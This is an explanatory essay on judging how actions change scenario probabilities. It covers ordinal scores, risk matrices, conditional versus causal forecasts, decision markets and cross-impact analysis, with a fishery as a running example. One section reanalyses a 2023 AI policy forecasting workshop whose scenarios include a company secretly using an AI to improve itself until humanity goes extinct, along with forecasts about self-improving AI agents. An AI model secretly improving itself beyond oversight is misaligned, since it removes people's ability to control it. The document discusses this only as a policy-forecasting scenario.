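| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: joint monitoring | + | 0 | − | − |
| B: cut own catch alone | − | + | − | − |
| C: trade threat | + | − | 0 | + |

Plus and minus marks show the direction of each effect but not its size. Row B has one gain and three losses, but the reader can't tell that the gain equals the three losses combined. The marks also can't be used to check that the changes in a row sum to zero. Counting each plus as 1 and each minus as −1 gives row B a total of −2, although its changes in points sum to zero.

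*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses a standard classification of scales to explain the difficulty. An ordinal scale, such as school grades, only puts things in order. An interval scale, such as temperature, also supports adding and subtracting. A ratio scale, such as weight or probability, supports multiplying and dividing as well. A rater who replaces a probability with a mark moves from a ratio scale to an ordinal one and can no longer do any of this arithmetic. Numbering the marks from 1 to 5 doesn't help, because the numbers are only labels.

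Adding stronger grades such as ++ and −− restores some information about size, but only if the raters mean the same thing by them. Two raters could agree that action B lowers the probability of S4 from 10% to 6% and raises that of S2 from 30% to 42%. A rater who thinks in percentage points might mark these changes − and ++, while one who thinks in relative changes might mark them −− and ++. They would then appear to disagree about S4 even though their estimates are the same. Raters can also appear to agree when they don't, for example if both write + but one means 2 points and the other means 10.

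Defining verbal grades may not be enough to make people interpret them the same way. The Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal grades very differently even when they had specific guidelines on what the terms meant. It also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of all responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, so the other three grades were little used.

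Tying each grade to a numerical range at least makes disagreements visible. One possible set for the fishery is:

| Mark | Change in points |
|---|---|
| ++ | a rise of 5 or more |
| + | a rise of 1 to just under 5 |
| 0 | a change of less than 1 either way |
| − | a fall of 1 to just under 5 |
| −− | a fall of 5 or more |

Action B becomes −−, ++, −, −. The ranges also make a weak form of the zero-sum check possible again. For example, a row marked ++, +, −, 0 is impossible because the first two scenarios gain at least 6 points together and the other two lose less than 6.

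The ranges have to meet without gaps. Krisper criticises a car safety standard, ISO 26262, in which one grade covers situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers and the next covers those that occur at least once a month for an average driver. It isn't clear where the boundary lies, or how many drivers count as "most". According to Krisper, a borderline score can decide whether a product falls into the strictest safety class or the one below, which takes half the development effort.

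Ranges in percentage points also hide large relative effects on rare scenarios. With the grades above, an action that cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% gets a 0. Planners who care about such scenarios need finer ranges for those columns, or a ratio next to the grade.

### Lessons from risk matrices

Safety engineers and project managers have used graded scores for decades in risk matrices, which combine a grade for how likely a hazard is with a grade for how severe it would be. The best-known criticism is Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Krisper retells an example from it in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably get the highest grade for frequency. The small spill is rated "negligible" in severity, which makes its overall risk medium,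 while the large spill is rated "marginal" or "critical", which makes its risk high. But the leak with the small spills loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the leak with the higher risk rating.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why better grade boundaries can't remove such errors entirely. If risk is probability times severity, hazards with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because the more severe of two equally risky hazards must be less probable. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve cuts through them. As a result, some hazards in a higher-rated cell can carry less risk than some in a lower-rated one. Cox proved that if every hazard in the top category is to carry more risk than every hazard in the bottom category, no top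 cell can share an edge with a bottom cell, so the matrix needs at least three categories.

Even a well-designed matrix gives many hazards the same rating. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random when the more likely hazards tend to be less severe.

This proof applies when planners multiply a grade for the size of an effect by a grade for the importance of the scenario. It doesn't apply directly to a column of marks in an effect table, because the marks aren't multiplied. Suppose a change of 1 to just under 5 percentage points scores 1, a change of 5 to 15 points scores 2, and stakes between $100 million and $1 billion also score 2. An action that lowers the probability of a scenario costing $900 million by 4 points scores 1 × 2 = 2 and reduces the expected loss by $36 million. An action that lowers the probability of a scenario costing $120 million by 5 points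 scores 2 × 2 = 4, twice as much, but reduces the expected loss by only $6 million, a sixth as much.

Krisper concludes that analysts should replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. Roponen and Salo are less critical of a related practice, scoring how strongly events influence one another. They consider scores without probabilities easy to use and well suited to exploration, but point out that analysts can't combine them with expected utility. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) object to such scores in safety work, where an estimate may overstate the risk but must not understate it (*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*).

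Marks therefore seem acceptable for a first pass through a long list of proposals, as long as nobody adds or multiplies them. For the actions that remain, a rater who can say what range a mark stands for can just as easily write the range. An entry such as "a fall of 2 to 6 points" allows for as much uncertainty as a minus sign, and planners can calculate with it.

### What to settle before filling in a cell

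Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. A common reason is that they compare the action with different alternatives, which changes the size of the effect. In Sprenger's example, the effect of beer on obesity depends on whether one compares three pints a day with two, or five with none. Similarly, if joint monitoring raises the probability of S1 from 40% to 44%, it adds 4 points compared with carrying on as before, but only 1 point compared with buying patrol boats that would raise it to 43%.

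"What we expect at the moment" is a poor alternative to compare an action with, because it may already include the action. Suppose the planners think there is an even chance that the country will start monitoring anyway. Their overall forecast for S1 is then 42%, halfway between 40% and 44%, and monitoring seems to add 2 points instead of 4. In general, if the action has a probability a of happening, comparing it with the overall forecast multiplies the true difference by 1 − a. Sprenger rejects this comparison because the strength of a cause shouldn't depend on how often people apply it. It would also make an action look less effective the more likely it was to go ahead.

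Raters also need to know whether to assume that the action goes ahead. "Propose joint monitoring" and "carry out joint monitoring" are different actions. If carrying it out adds 4 points to S1, the neighbour has a 30% chance of accepting the proposal, and a rejected proposal changes nothing, then proposing it adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. It is usually clearer to rate the action as adopted and record the chance of adoption separately, since that chance depends on who makes the proposal and when.

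The date at which the planners judge the scenarios matters most for actions that speed things up. Suppose monitoring leads the two countries to sign a treaty in 2029 that they would otherwise have signed in 2033. Monitoring then makes an agreement much more likely if the planners judge the scenarios at the end of 2030, but makes almost no difference if they judge them at the end of 2035.

The scale of the action needs a number too. "Cut the catch" could mean a cut of 5% or 50%, and raters can't assume that half the cut would have half the effect. A small cut might achieve nothing if boats still take more fish than the stock can replace.

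With all of this settled, the question for the first cell of row A might be: "If both countries record every landing in a shared database from January 2028, instead of keeping separate records as they do now, how does that change the probability that, on 31 December 2035, the stock has recovered and a quota agreement is in force?"

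## Why a conditional forecast is not yet an effect

A rater can misread even this carefully worded question by picturing the futures in which the two countries share a database and estimating how many of them end with a recovered stock and an agreement. But countries that share a database probably had good relations beforehand, and good relations also make a quota agreement more likely. The rater would then credit the database with the effect of the good relations.

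### Learning that an action happened and making it happen

Statisticians write P(S | A) for the probability of scenario S given that action A happens. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced P(S | do(A)) for the probability of S if someone intervenes to make A happen, leaving everything before it unchanged. Each cell in an effect table should contain the difference P(S | do(A)) − P(S | do(not A)).

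Suppose the neighbouring country has a new government, which is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. The fisheries minister knows which it is from private reports. There is an 80% chance that she starts joint monitoring if the neighbour is friendly and a 20% chance if it is hostile. In both cases, monitoring adds 2 percentage points to the probability of an agreement, the same overall effect as in the original fishery table.

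| Probability of an agreement | Friendly neighbour | Hostile neighbour | Given that it happens | If someone makes it happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 82% | 42% | 74% | 62% |
| No monitoring | 80% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Difference in points | 2 | 2 | 26 | 2 |

An outside forecaster who hears that monitoring has started will infer that the neighbour is probably friendly. The minister starts monitoring in half of all cases, and the neighbour is friendly in 80% of those, so the forecast is 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 42 = 74%. If the forecaster hears that the minister decided against monitoring, the forecast is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48%. Both forecasts are correct, but the 26-point gap between them is 13 times the causal effect of 2 points.

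The forecaster can find the causal effect by weighting the two cases by their original probabilities. This gives 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 42% = 62% with monitoring and 60% without. The method works only if the forecaster has thought of every common cause that matters.

Common causes are a familiar problem in medicine. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little.

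The error can also go the other way. If governments mostly make trade threats when talks are already failing, few threats will be followed by an agreement, even if each threat makes one slightly more likely. Dynomight gives a similar example about Tesla. Suppose replacing Elon Musk as chief executive would slightly raise the share price, but the chair of the board is rumoured to want to ruin him. Firing him would make the rumours more credible, and a chair with that aim might harm the company in other ways. A forecaster could then reasonably expect a lower share price if the board fires Musk, even though the firing itself would raise it.

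Reverse causation is a separate problem, in which the outcome leads to the action. A government may cut its catch because the fish stock is already falling, which makes the cuts appear to cause the decline. Dynomight points out that forecasters can reduce this problem by asking about an action next week and an outcome six months later. This timing doesn't remove common causes, though, because the chair's motives would still affect both the firing and the later share price.

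### Causal and evidential expected utility

Decision theorists disagree about which of the two probabilities a rational person should use. Evidential decision theory uses Jeffrey's formula from the disarmament example:

EV(A) = v(A, S₁) × P(S₁ | A) + … + v(A, Sₙ) × P(Sₙ | A)

Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probabilities. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, use the probability that S₁ would come about if the agent did A, and likewise for the other scenarios. Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, starts from complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does. He works out the value of the act under each hypothesis and weights it by the probability of the hypothesis before the agent chooses:

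U(A) = v(A, K₁) × P(K₁) + … + v(A, Kₘ) × P(Kₘ)

In the fishery, monitoring raises the chance of an agreement from 80% to 82% under the hypothesis that the neighbour is friendly, and from 40% to 42% under the hypothesis that it is hostile. Lewis's formula therefore uses the 62% and 60% from the last column of the table.

The choice of formula can change the decision. Suppose an agreement is worth $100 million, monitoring costs $10 million, and an adviser who hasn't seen the minister's reports calculates the expected values. With the evidential figures, the expected value is $74 million − $10 million = $64 million with monitoring and $48 million without it, so the adviser would recommend monitoring. With the causal figures, it is $62 million − $10 million = $52 million with monitoring and $60 million without it, so the adviser would reject monitoring.

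The minister herself would get the same answer from both formulas. She already knows whether the neighbour is friendly, so her decision gives her no evidence about it. If the neighbour is friendly, she compares 82% with 80%. Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply that people who know their own reasons for acting usually have conditional probabilities that match the causal ones. This reply is less helpful for effect tables, because the raters are usually not the people who will decide.

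The two theories still disagree in Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains $1 million only if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the player to take that box alone. The player can take just the closed box, or also take an open one containing $1,000. The evidential probability that the million is there is 99% for a player who takes one box and 1% for a player who takes both. The causal probability is the same for both choices, because the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty. Price (2011) describes the dispute as one over priority, in which people who take both boxes put their causal beliefs ahead of their evidential ones and people who take one box do the reverse.

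Planners can fill in a table without settling this dispute. If they label a cell as an action's effect, the cell should contain the causal figure. A reader who prefers evidential decision theory can ask for the conditional probabilities separately.

### The 2023 AI Pathways workshop

A 2023 workshop on AI policy shows how easily readers can mistake conditional forecasts for effects. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought together about 20 professional forecasters and specialists for two days to find the policies that would most reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Aldred (2023) reported the results in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*.

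The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 with two uncertainties in mind: how suddenly AI would advance (and whether one system or several would lead), and whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete.

- **The Pause Perdures:** society chooses to limit AI to roughly the level of the time and enforces the limit.
- **Gatekeeper:** an internationally governed organisation controls a single, far superior AI system and helps prevent rivals.
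- **Accelerando, Diminuendo:** competing companies build powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions to them, and human life gets worse without anyone understanding why.
- **Crash on Takeoff:** a company secretly uses an AI system to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The participants did not rate each policy against these four futures. They identified developments that could lead towards one scenario or another, then made forecasts about those developments and about related policies. Five or six people answered each question on average, and Aldred reports the medians. The main conditional forecasts were:

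| Event | Condition | If the condition holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions and model export controls | 60% | 90% |
| More than 10 developers at the forefront in 2030 | Compute restrictions | 68% | 51% |
| US compute restrictions by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe before then | 30% | 10% |

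An API is an interface through which programs send requests to an AI model. The proposed restrictions would have stopped language models from calling themselves through an API. Programs such as Auto-GPT had just turned language models into agents, and participants worried that these agents might repeatedly improve the code around the model. The export controls would have made it illegal for anyone in the United States to release the most powerful models openly.

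The participants thought none of these policies was likely. They gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and both policies together a 5% chance. They gave a 15% chance each to limits on computing capacity by 2027 and compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and a 7% chance by 2028 to firmware that tracks how chips are used. They also gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on the transparency of large training runs by 2030, and a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to restraint before 2027.

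Aldred concludes from the 90% and 67% that raising the chance of API restrictions is "potentially a high impact intervention" for anyone worried about self-improving agents. That would follow if the restrictions caused the whole 23-point difference, since a campaign that raised their chance by 10 points would then lower the probability of self-improvement by 2.3 points. But the participants estimated how likely self-improvement would be in futures with the restrictions, and those futures could also differ in other ways that affect self-improvement.

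### The effect of API restrictions alone

The workshop's figures suggest one such difference, but only if we treat the medians as one person's beliefs. This is a strong assumption, because different people may have answered different questions, and a group's medians can be incoherent even if each member's answers are coherent.

Out of 100 possible futures, 7 have API restrictions and 5 of those also have export controls, so 2 have API restrictions alone. Agents improve themselves in 67% of the 7, which is 4.69 futures, and in 60% of the 5, which is 3 futures. They therefore improve themselves in 1.69 of the 2 futures with API restrictions alone, or 84.5%. That is only 5.5 points below the 90% in futures without API restrictions.

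If self-improvement were as likely in the 7 futures with API restrictions as in those without, it would happen in 6.3 of them instead of 4.69, a difference of 1.61. The futures that also have export controls account for 1.5 of this difference, or about 93%. A campaign that raised the chance of API restrictions by 10 points without affecting export controls would therefore lower the probability of self-improvement by about 0.55 points instead of 2.3, even if the remaining 5.5-point difference were entirely causal.

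The 84.5% figure is sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. If the chance of both policies were 4%, the same calculation would give about 76%. If it were 5.5%, the result would be about 93%, and API restrictions alone would seem to make self-improvement slightly more likely. The 5.5-point difference is therefore not a reliable estimate of the true effect. The calculation is more useful as a warning that the 23-point difference mostly reflects a package of two policies.

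The futures with both policies may look safer for several reasons. The policies may work well only together, since people could avoid the API by running an openly released model on their own computers. The export controls may account for most of the reduction in risk. Or a government that adopts both may take the danger seriously and do other things to reduce it. API restrictions could also make export controls more likely by building political support, in which case part of the larger difference would be a real effect of the restrictions. We can't separate these explanations using the forecasts alone.

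Timing is another problem, because Aldred gives a date for the policies but none for the self-improvement. If agents improved themselves in 2025 and lawmakers responded with API restrictions in 2026, that future would count as one with both self-improvement and restrictions. Such cases would raise the 67% and make the policy look less effective than it was.

### When a disaster leads to the policy

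Reverse causation is easier to see in the forecast about compute restrictions, which limit how much computing power developers may use to train a model. Participants gave such restrictions a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first and 10% otherwise, because they expected a disaster to win support for policies that had seemed too extreme. Similarly, in one group's story for "The Pause Perdures", terrorists use an AI system to blackmail politicians, and the public reaction leads countries to agree on a pause.

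Someone filling in an effect table might reverse the question and ask how likely a catastrophe is given the restrictions. Answering that requires the overall chance of a moderate catastrophe before the deadline. The workshop's median estimate was 80% by 2030, for a category that included any disaster serious enough for a senior official of one of five major powers to express concern publicly. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance by 2025 was 20%.

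At an illustrative 20% probability of catastrophe, 20 of 100 futures have one, and 6 of those get compute restrictions. Of the other 80, 8 get restrictions. A catastrophe happens in 6 of the 14 futures with restrictions (43%) but in only 14 of the 86 without them (16%). A planner who copied the difference into an effect table would record that restrictions raise the probability of a catastrophe by 27 percentage points. But in these futures the catastrophes came first, so the restrictions couldn't have caused them. A different starting probability would change the size of the error but not its direction, since the odds ratio would still be about 3.9.

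Counting only catastrophes that happen after the restrictions take effect would remove this error, but not the error from a common cause. For example, AI systems could turn out to be more dangerous than expected, which could lead to both restrictions and more catastrophes.

Some of the workshop's deadlines have since passed, including the one for compute restrictions by 2025. The outcome could provide evidence about either the 10% or the 30%, but not both, because a catastrophe either came first or it didn't. The same limit applies to API restrictions. Nobody can learn whether 67% was a good forecast unless the restrictions pass, and then nobody can see what would have happened without them.

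### Decision markets

Since the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson has argued for decision markets, which pay people to make conditional forecasts. *Conditional Markets*, a set of his slides from 2002, gives the example of moving troops. Traders bet on whether there will be a war if the troops move, and separately on whether there will be one if they don't. The organisers refund the bets for whichever option the government rejects. The government compares the prices, which estimate P(war | move) and P(war | don't move). Hanson later called the use of such markets in government "futarchy", and in *My Best Idea* (2026) he still ranks the general idea as his insight with the biggest expected impact.

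In 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets let people trade on each party's share of the US presidential vote, conditional on who became the Republican nominee. Berg and Rietz (2003) argued in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* that such prices could help people make decisions. But a party choosing a nominee would have to interpret the prices carefully, because the price for a candidate also reflects the circumstances in which the party would nominate that candidate.

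Critics have made this objection repeatedly. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, describes a case where North Korea's leadership influences both who wins a US election and whether a nuclear strike follows. The market price of a bet on a strike, conditional on one candidate's victory, then partly reflects who leads North Korea. Dynomight made the general argument in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and again in the 2025 post.

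Letting the market's price make the decision can still fail, even though no official's hidden motives can then influence the choice. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads, and the organisers flip only the coin with the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice. But if traders expect someone to discover which way coin B lands before the market closes, a contract on coin B is a bargain, because its price will rise and it will pay $1 if the coin always lands heads, while its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund if it always lands tails.

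Bolton Bailey, a user of the online prediction market Manifold, ran this experiment with play coins and announced that he would reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before closing. The price of coin B rose to 90%, according to the Manifold newsletter *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The newsletter objects that real decisions rarely have such exactly known odds or so convenient a revelation. In a second experiment it describes, traders used a decision market to beat a single opponent at rock paper scissors, four games to three, though the newsletter does not present this as a meaningful test.

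Hanson accepts that the bias exists but considers it avoidable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), he says it arises when someone decides using information that appeared after traders set prices. In Bailey's version, traders could correct the price after the revelation, so Dynomight proposed a second version. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market settles at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B's nature. Hanson agrees that in this version the price would be badly wrong even just before the decision.

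The market settles before the revelation in half of all cases. If coin B has the higher price, the organisers flip it in all of these, and also whenever they have revealed it to be always heads. Out of 100 cases, they flip it in 50 + 29.5 = 79.5, and it lands heads in 59. Traders should therefore pay about 74 cents (59/79.5) for coin B, which is 15 cents too much, and the organisers will flip the worse coin whenever the market settles early. This does little harm because the coins are almost equally good, but a planner who copied the price into a table as coin B's chance of heads would overstate that chance by 15 percentage points.

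One commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the bias mostly affects options the market is unlikely to choose, so the best option could still have the highest price. Even if that is true, it doesn't help much with an effect table, because planners need to know the size of the effect in every cell.

Dynomight also asked Hanson whether he believed that prices converge to P(S | do(A)). Hanson replied that they converge to whichever conditional estimate wins the most bets, and that decision makers should use that estimate. The fishery example is a problem for this reply. Traders who haven't seen the minister's reports win bets by using 74%, but an adviser who used that estimate would greatly overrate monitoring.

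Hanson's practical advice deals with this case better. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends announcing clearly when the decision is about to happen, and either letting people with inside information trade or telling the traders what the decision maker knows. If the minister revealed that the neighbour was friendly, the prices would move to 82 and 80 cents and show the correct effect. For cases where nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson suggests holding a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as an option.

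### Randomised decisions

Another remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. If a coin toss decided whether the fishery got joint monitoring, the neighbour would be friendly in half of the cases with monitoring and half of those without. The conditional forecasts would then be 62% and 60%, the same as the causal ones. Medical researchers randomise treatments for the same reason.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomizing only a small share of decisions. The decision maker rolls two dice and, only if both show a one, tosses a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders' bets count only when this happens, on average once in 36 rolls. The decision maker keeps control the rest of the time, but most bets are refunded, so traders have less reason to study the question.

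Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, though not of what happens with it. A reader of the post doubted that this would work unless the bets applied only to the random rejections. Whether it works seems to depend on how close the decision is. If the market is almost certain to favour a proposal, nearly every rejection will be random. If the market has a 50% chance of favouring it, only 1 rejection in 21 will be random, and the others will still reflect whatever made the proposal look bad.

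Randomising also affects whether experts have a reason to be honest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to make a forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind. Her solar forecast never gets a score, and she gets zero for wind because she didn't improve that forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse option, and she can expect a score of 2/9 for the correction.

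*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that a market can give every expert a strict reason to be honest only if every action has some chance of being taken. The organisers divide each score by the probability of the action they took. A forecast about an action with a 10% chance is therefore scored one time in ten, at ten times the usual score, so the expert's expected reward no longer depends on which action the organisers prefer.

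A decision maker who randomises must sometimes take an action that everyone expects to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that making such choices rarer doesn't remove the difficulty, because small probabilities lead to highly variable rewards and large possible losses for the organisers. A government could reasonably randomise which harbours it inspects, but it is hard to imagine one deciding at random whether to make a trade threat.

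A decision maker who wants only a recommendation doesn't have to randomise. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable payment can lead a single expert to name the best action honestly, including when the decision maker wants to maximise expected value. But a recommendation doesn't supply the estimates an effect table needs. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises later work as showing that, when the reports determine the decision, the decision maker can get truthful reports only about the expected utility of the recommended action.

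### How to word the question

Planners who can't randomise an action can still ask raters to imagine that chance decides it. For the fishery, the question from the previous section could become:

> "On 1 January 2028, a coin toss decides whether both countries start recording every landing in a shared database or keep their separate records. Everything before that date is the same in both cases, and only the person who tosses the coin knows about the toss. What is the probability that, on 31 December 2035, the stock has recovered and a quota agreement is in force (a) if the countries start the database and (b) if they don't?"

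The coin stops raters from inferring that the countries must have been on good terms. It is kept secret because part of an action's effect may come from how other people interpret it. If the fishing industry takes the database as a sign that the governments are serious, its reaction is a real effect of the database. An industry that knew about the coin might react differently.

Raters should keep the past fixed but let later events change. The common instruction to "assume everything else stays the same" is too strong, because it would exclude the fishing industry's response and any later policy that the database makes possible. "Assume that everything up to the decision is the same" is more accurate.

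A coin toss sounds odd for a law, so the planners can use a close vote instead. The AI Pathways participants could have answered this question:

> "Suppose a vote in Congress on API restrictions is tied, and one undecided member's choice settles it. Export controls on AI models are not yet law. What is the probability that AI agents improve themselves during the following three years if the restrictions pass, and if they fail?"

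Raters still have to imagine a Congress that is evenly divided on the issue, which may differ from the most likely Congress. But they assume the same Congress in both answers, so the difference between the answers should mostly reflect the law's effect. To learn about the package as well, the organisers could ask for four probabilities: with neither policy, with API restrictions alone, with export controls alone, and with both.

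It also helps to ask for the ordinary conditional forecast next to the causal one: "Suppose you learn only that the countries started the database in January 2028. What is the probability now?" A rater who answers 74% to this and 62% to the coin-toss question can explain the 12-point difference. A rater who gives the same answer to both may believe there are no common causes, or may not have noticed that the questions differ, so the planners should ask which is true before they fill in the cell.

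## How an action reaches a scenario through intermediate events

The coin-toss question specifies what raters should compare, but they may still find it hard to answer because a lot can happen between a decision in 2028 and the state of a fish stock in 2035. It is often easier to judge the effect in steps. Raters first estimate how the action changes the probability of an intermediate event, and then how that event changes the probability of the scenario.

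Suppose the village cooperative from the earlier example writes scenarios for its own bay. It is thinking of paying for a survey of the bay's spawning grounds and wants to know how much the survey would raise the probability that the bay's fish stock has recovered by the end of 2035. The survey might help indirectly, by persuading the regional council to close the spawning grounds to trawlers, which might let the stock recover. A former councillor can judge the survey's effect on the council and a marine biologist can judge the closure's effect on the fish, though neither could judge the whole effect alone.

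Roponen and Salo mention another possible advantage of conditional questions. Estimating a scenario's overall probability requires averaging over every uncertainty the question leaves open, and a conditional question settles one of them. Gordon's method depends on the assumption that this makes the answers more accurate, but he calls that assumption unproved in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994).

### One chain from action to scenario

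Let E be the event that the council closes the spawning grounds by 2030, and S the scenario in which the stock recovers. The former councillor thinks the survey would raise the probability of E from 30% to 50%. The biologist gives S a probability of 60% with a closure and 20% without one. The overall probability of S is the average of these two figures, weighted by how likely a closure is:

P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) + P(not E) × P(S | not E)

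- Without the survey: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%
- With the survey: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The survey therefore adds 8 percentage points. A shorter way to get there is to multiply the two effects, since 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. (The biologist's 40-point difference has to be an effect of the closure itself, not of some common cause.)

Because the effects multiply, an action can't change a scenario's probability by more points than it changes the probability of the event in between. If the survey raises the chance of a recovery by 8 points, and a recovery would raise the cooperative's chance of surviving by 50 points, the survey would raise the chance of survival by 4 points. An action usually has a small effect through a long chain of events, even when every step sounds convincing.

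The calculation assumes that the survey affects the stock only through the closure. But the cooperative's members might use the survey's maps to avoid the spawning grounds voluntarily. If that raised the chance of recovery without a closure from 20% to 26%, the survey would raise the overall chance of recovery by 11 points instead of 8, to 43%. Poachers could use the same maps, which would reduce the effect.

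It also assumes that the 60% and 20% stay the same when the cooperative pays for the survey. The biologist probably had a typical closure in mind when she said 60%. But in 20 of 100 possible futures, the council closes the grounds only because of the survey, and a council that needed so much persuading may not enforce the closure well. If the stock recovered in only 40% of those futures, the total chance of recovery would be 18% + 8% + 10% = 36%, and the survey would have half the effect.

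### Cross-impact analysis

Actions often set off several events that also influence one another. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to account for these influences. They first used it in *Future*, a game that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of other events. Players could also invest in an event they wanted. Gordon points out that the best strategy might be to invest instead in an event two or three steps earlier that made the desired one more likely.

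In 1968, Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program at the University of California, Los Angeles. The procedure that Gordon describes in 1994 has five steps:

1. Analysts choose the events, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Experts estimate the probability that each event happens by a certain year.
3. For every pair of events, the experts answer the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?", and then the same question in the other direction.
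4. A program picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the others. It continues until it has decided every event.
5. The program repeats this many times. The share of runs in which an event happens becomes its new probability.

The adjustments in step 4 use odds ratios. In one of Gordon's examples, an event has an initial probability of 25%, which rises to 60% if a second event occurs. Its odds go from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies the odds by 4.5 whenever the second event occurs.

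To test a policy, the analysts change the inputs to reflect its immediate effects and run the program again. In the bay, they could change an event's initial probability, such as raising that of a closure from 30% to 50%; add a new event, such as members voluntarily avoiding the grounds; or change how one event affects another, such as weakening the effect of a closure on the stock. A policy test can therefore include the complications that the simple chain leaves out.

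*Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems* (Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer, 1970) tried the method on questions from economics, political science and technology assessment. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) used a variant to compare policy responses to an imaginary crisis in South Asia.

Gordon illustrates the policy test with five events in the chemical industry. One of them, greater government intervention in innovation, has an initial probability of 20%. He sets this probability to 100% and reports the resulting probabilities of the other four events.

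| Event | Initial probability | Stated probability if the government intervenes | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics grows sixfold | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| Much chemical research moves to computers | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Chemical industry expands into textiles | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 40% | 29% |

Gordon concludes that the main consequence of intervention is the rise from 20% to 29% in the last row. But the inputs already listed 40% as that row's probability given intervention. All four results lie about halfway between the initial probability and the one stated in the inputs, as do the results of his other test, in which he sets the probability of the move to computers to 100%.

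The random order of the events probably explains this. In about half of the runs, the program decides whether returns decline before it decides whether the government intervenes, so the intervention comes too late to affect them. Random ordering makes no sense for an action that the planners are about to take, though it might be realistic for two events that could happen in either order. It would also cut most direct effects in an effect table by about half. Planners can avoid the problem by having the program decide the action first. *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016) proposes a version in which every part of the model has a position in time.

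### Judgements that cannot all be true

The formula for the chain also tests whether a set of judgements is coherent. Suppose the cooperative's chair insists that the stock has a 45% chance of recovering without the survey. If the chance of a closure is 30% and the biologist's figures are right, the weighted average is 32%. The average would reach 45% only if the chance of a closure were 62.5%. At least one of the four numbers must change, but the formula doesn't show which.

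In Gordon's procedure, the experts state an event's probability only for the case where the other event happens, so the test is weaker. He gives an example in which event n has a probability of 50% and event m a probability of 60%. Out of 100 futures, the two must occur together in at least 10 and at most 50. The probability of n given m therefore has to lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 17% and 83%. In general, the limits are:

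[P(n) + P(m) − 1] / P(m) ≤ P(n | m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

The lower limit is 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and the upper limit is 1 if it gives more than 1. An expert whose conditional probability falls outside the limits has to revise either that probability or one of the initial ones. Gordon thinks what people learn from this is one of the method's main benefits.

Judgements can pass the test and still contradict each other. In the chemical example, the sixfold growth of plastics has a probability of 15% and makes intervention 30% likely, so both happen in 0.15 × 30% = 4.5% of futures. Intervention has a probability of 20% and makes the growth of plastics 10% likely, so both happen in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of futures, but the two results should be equal.

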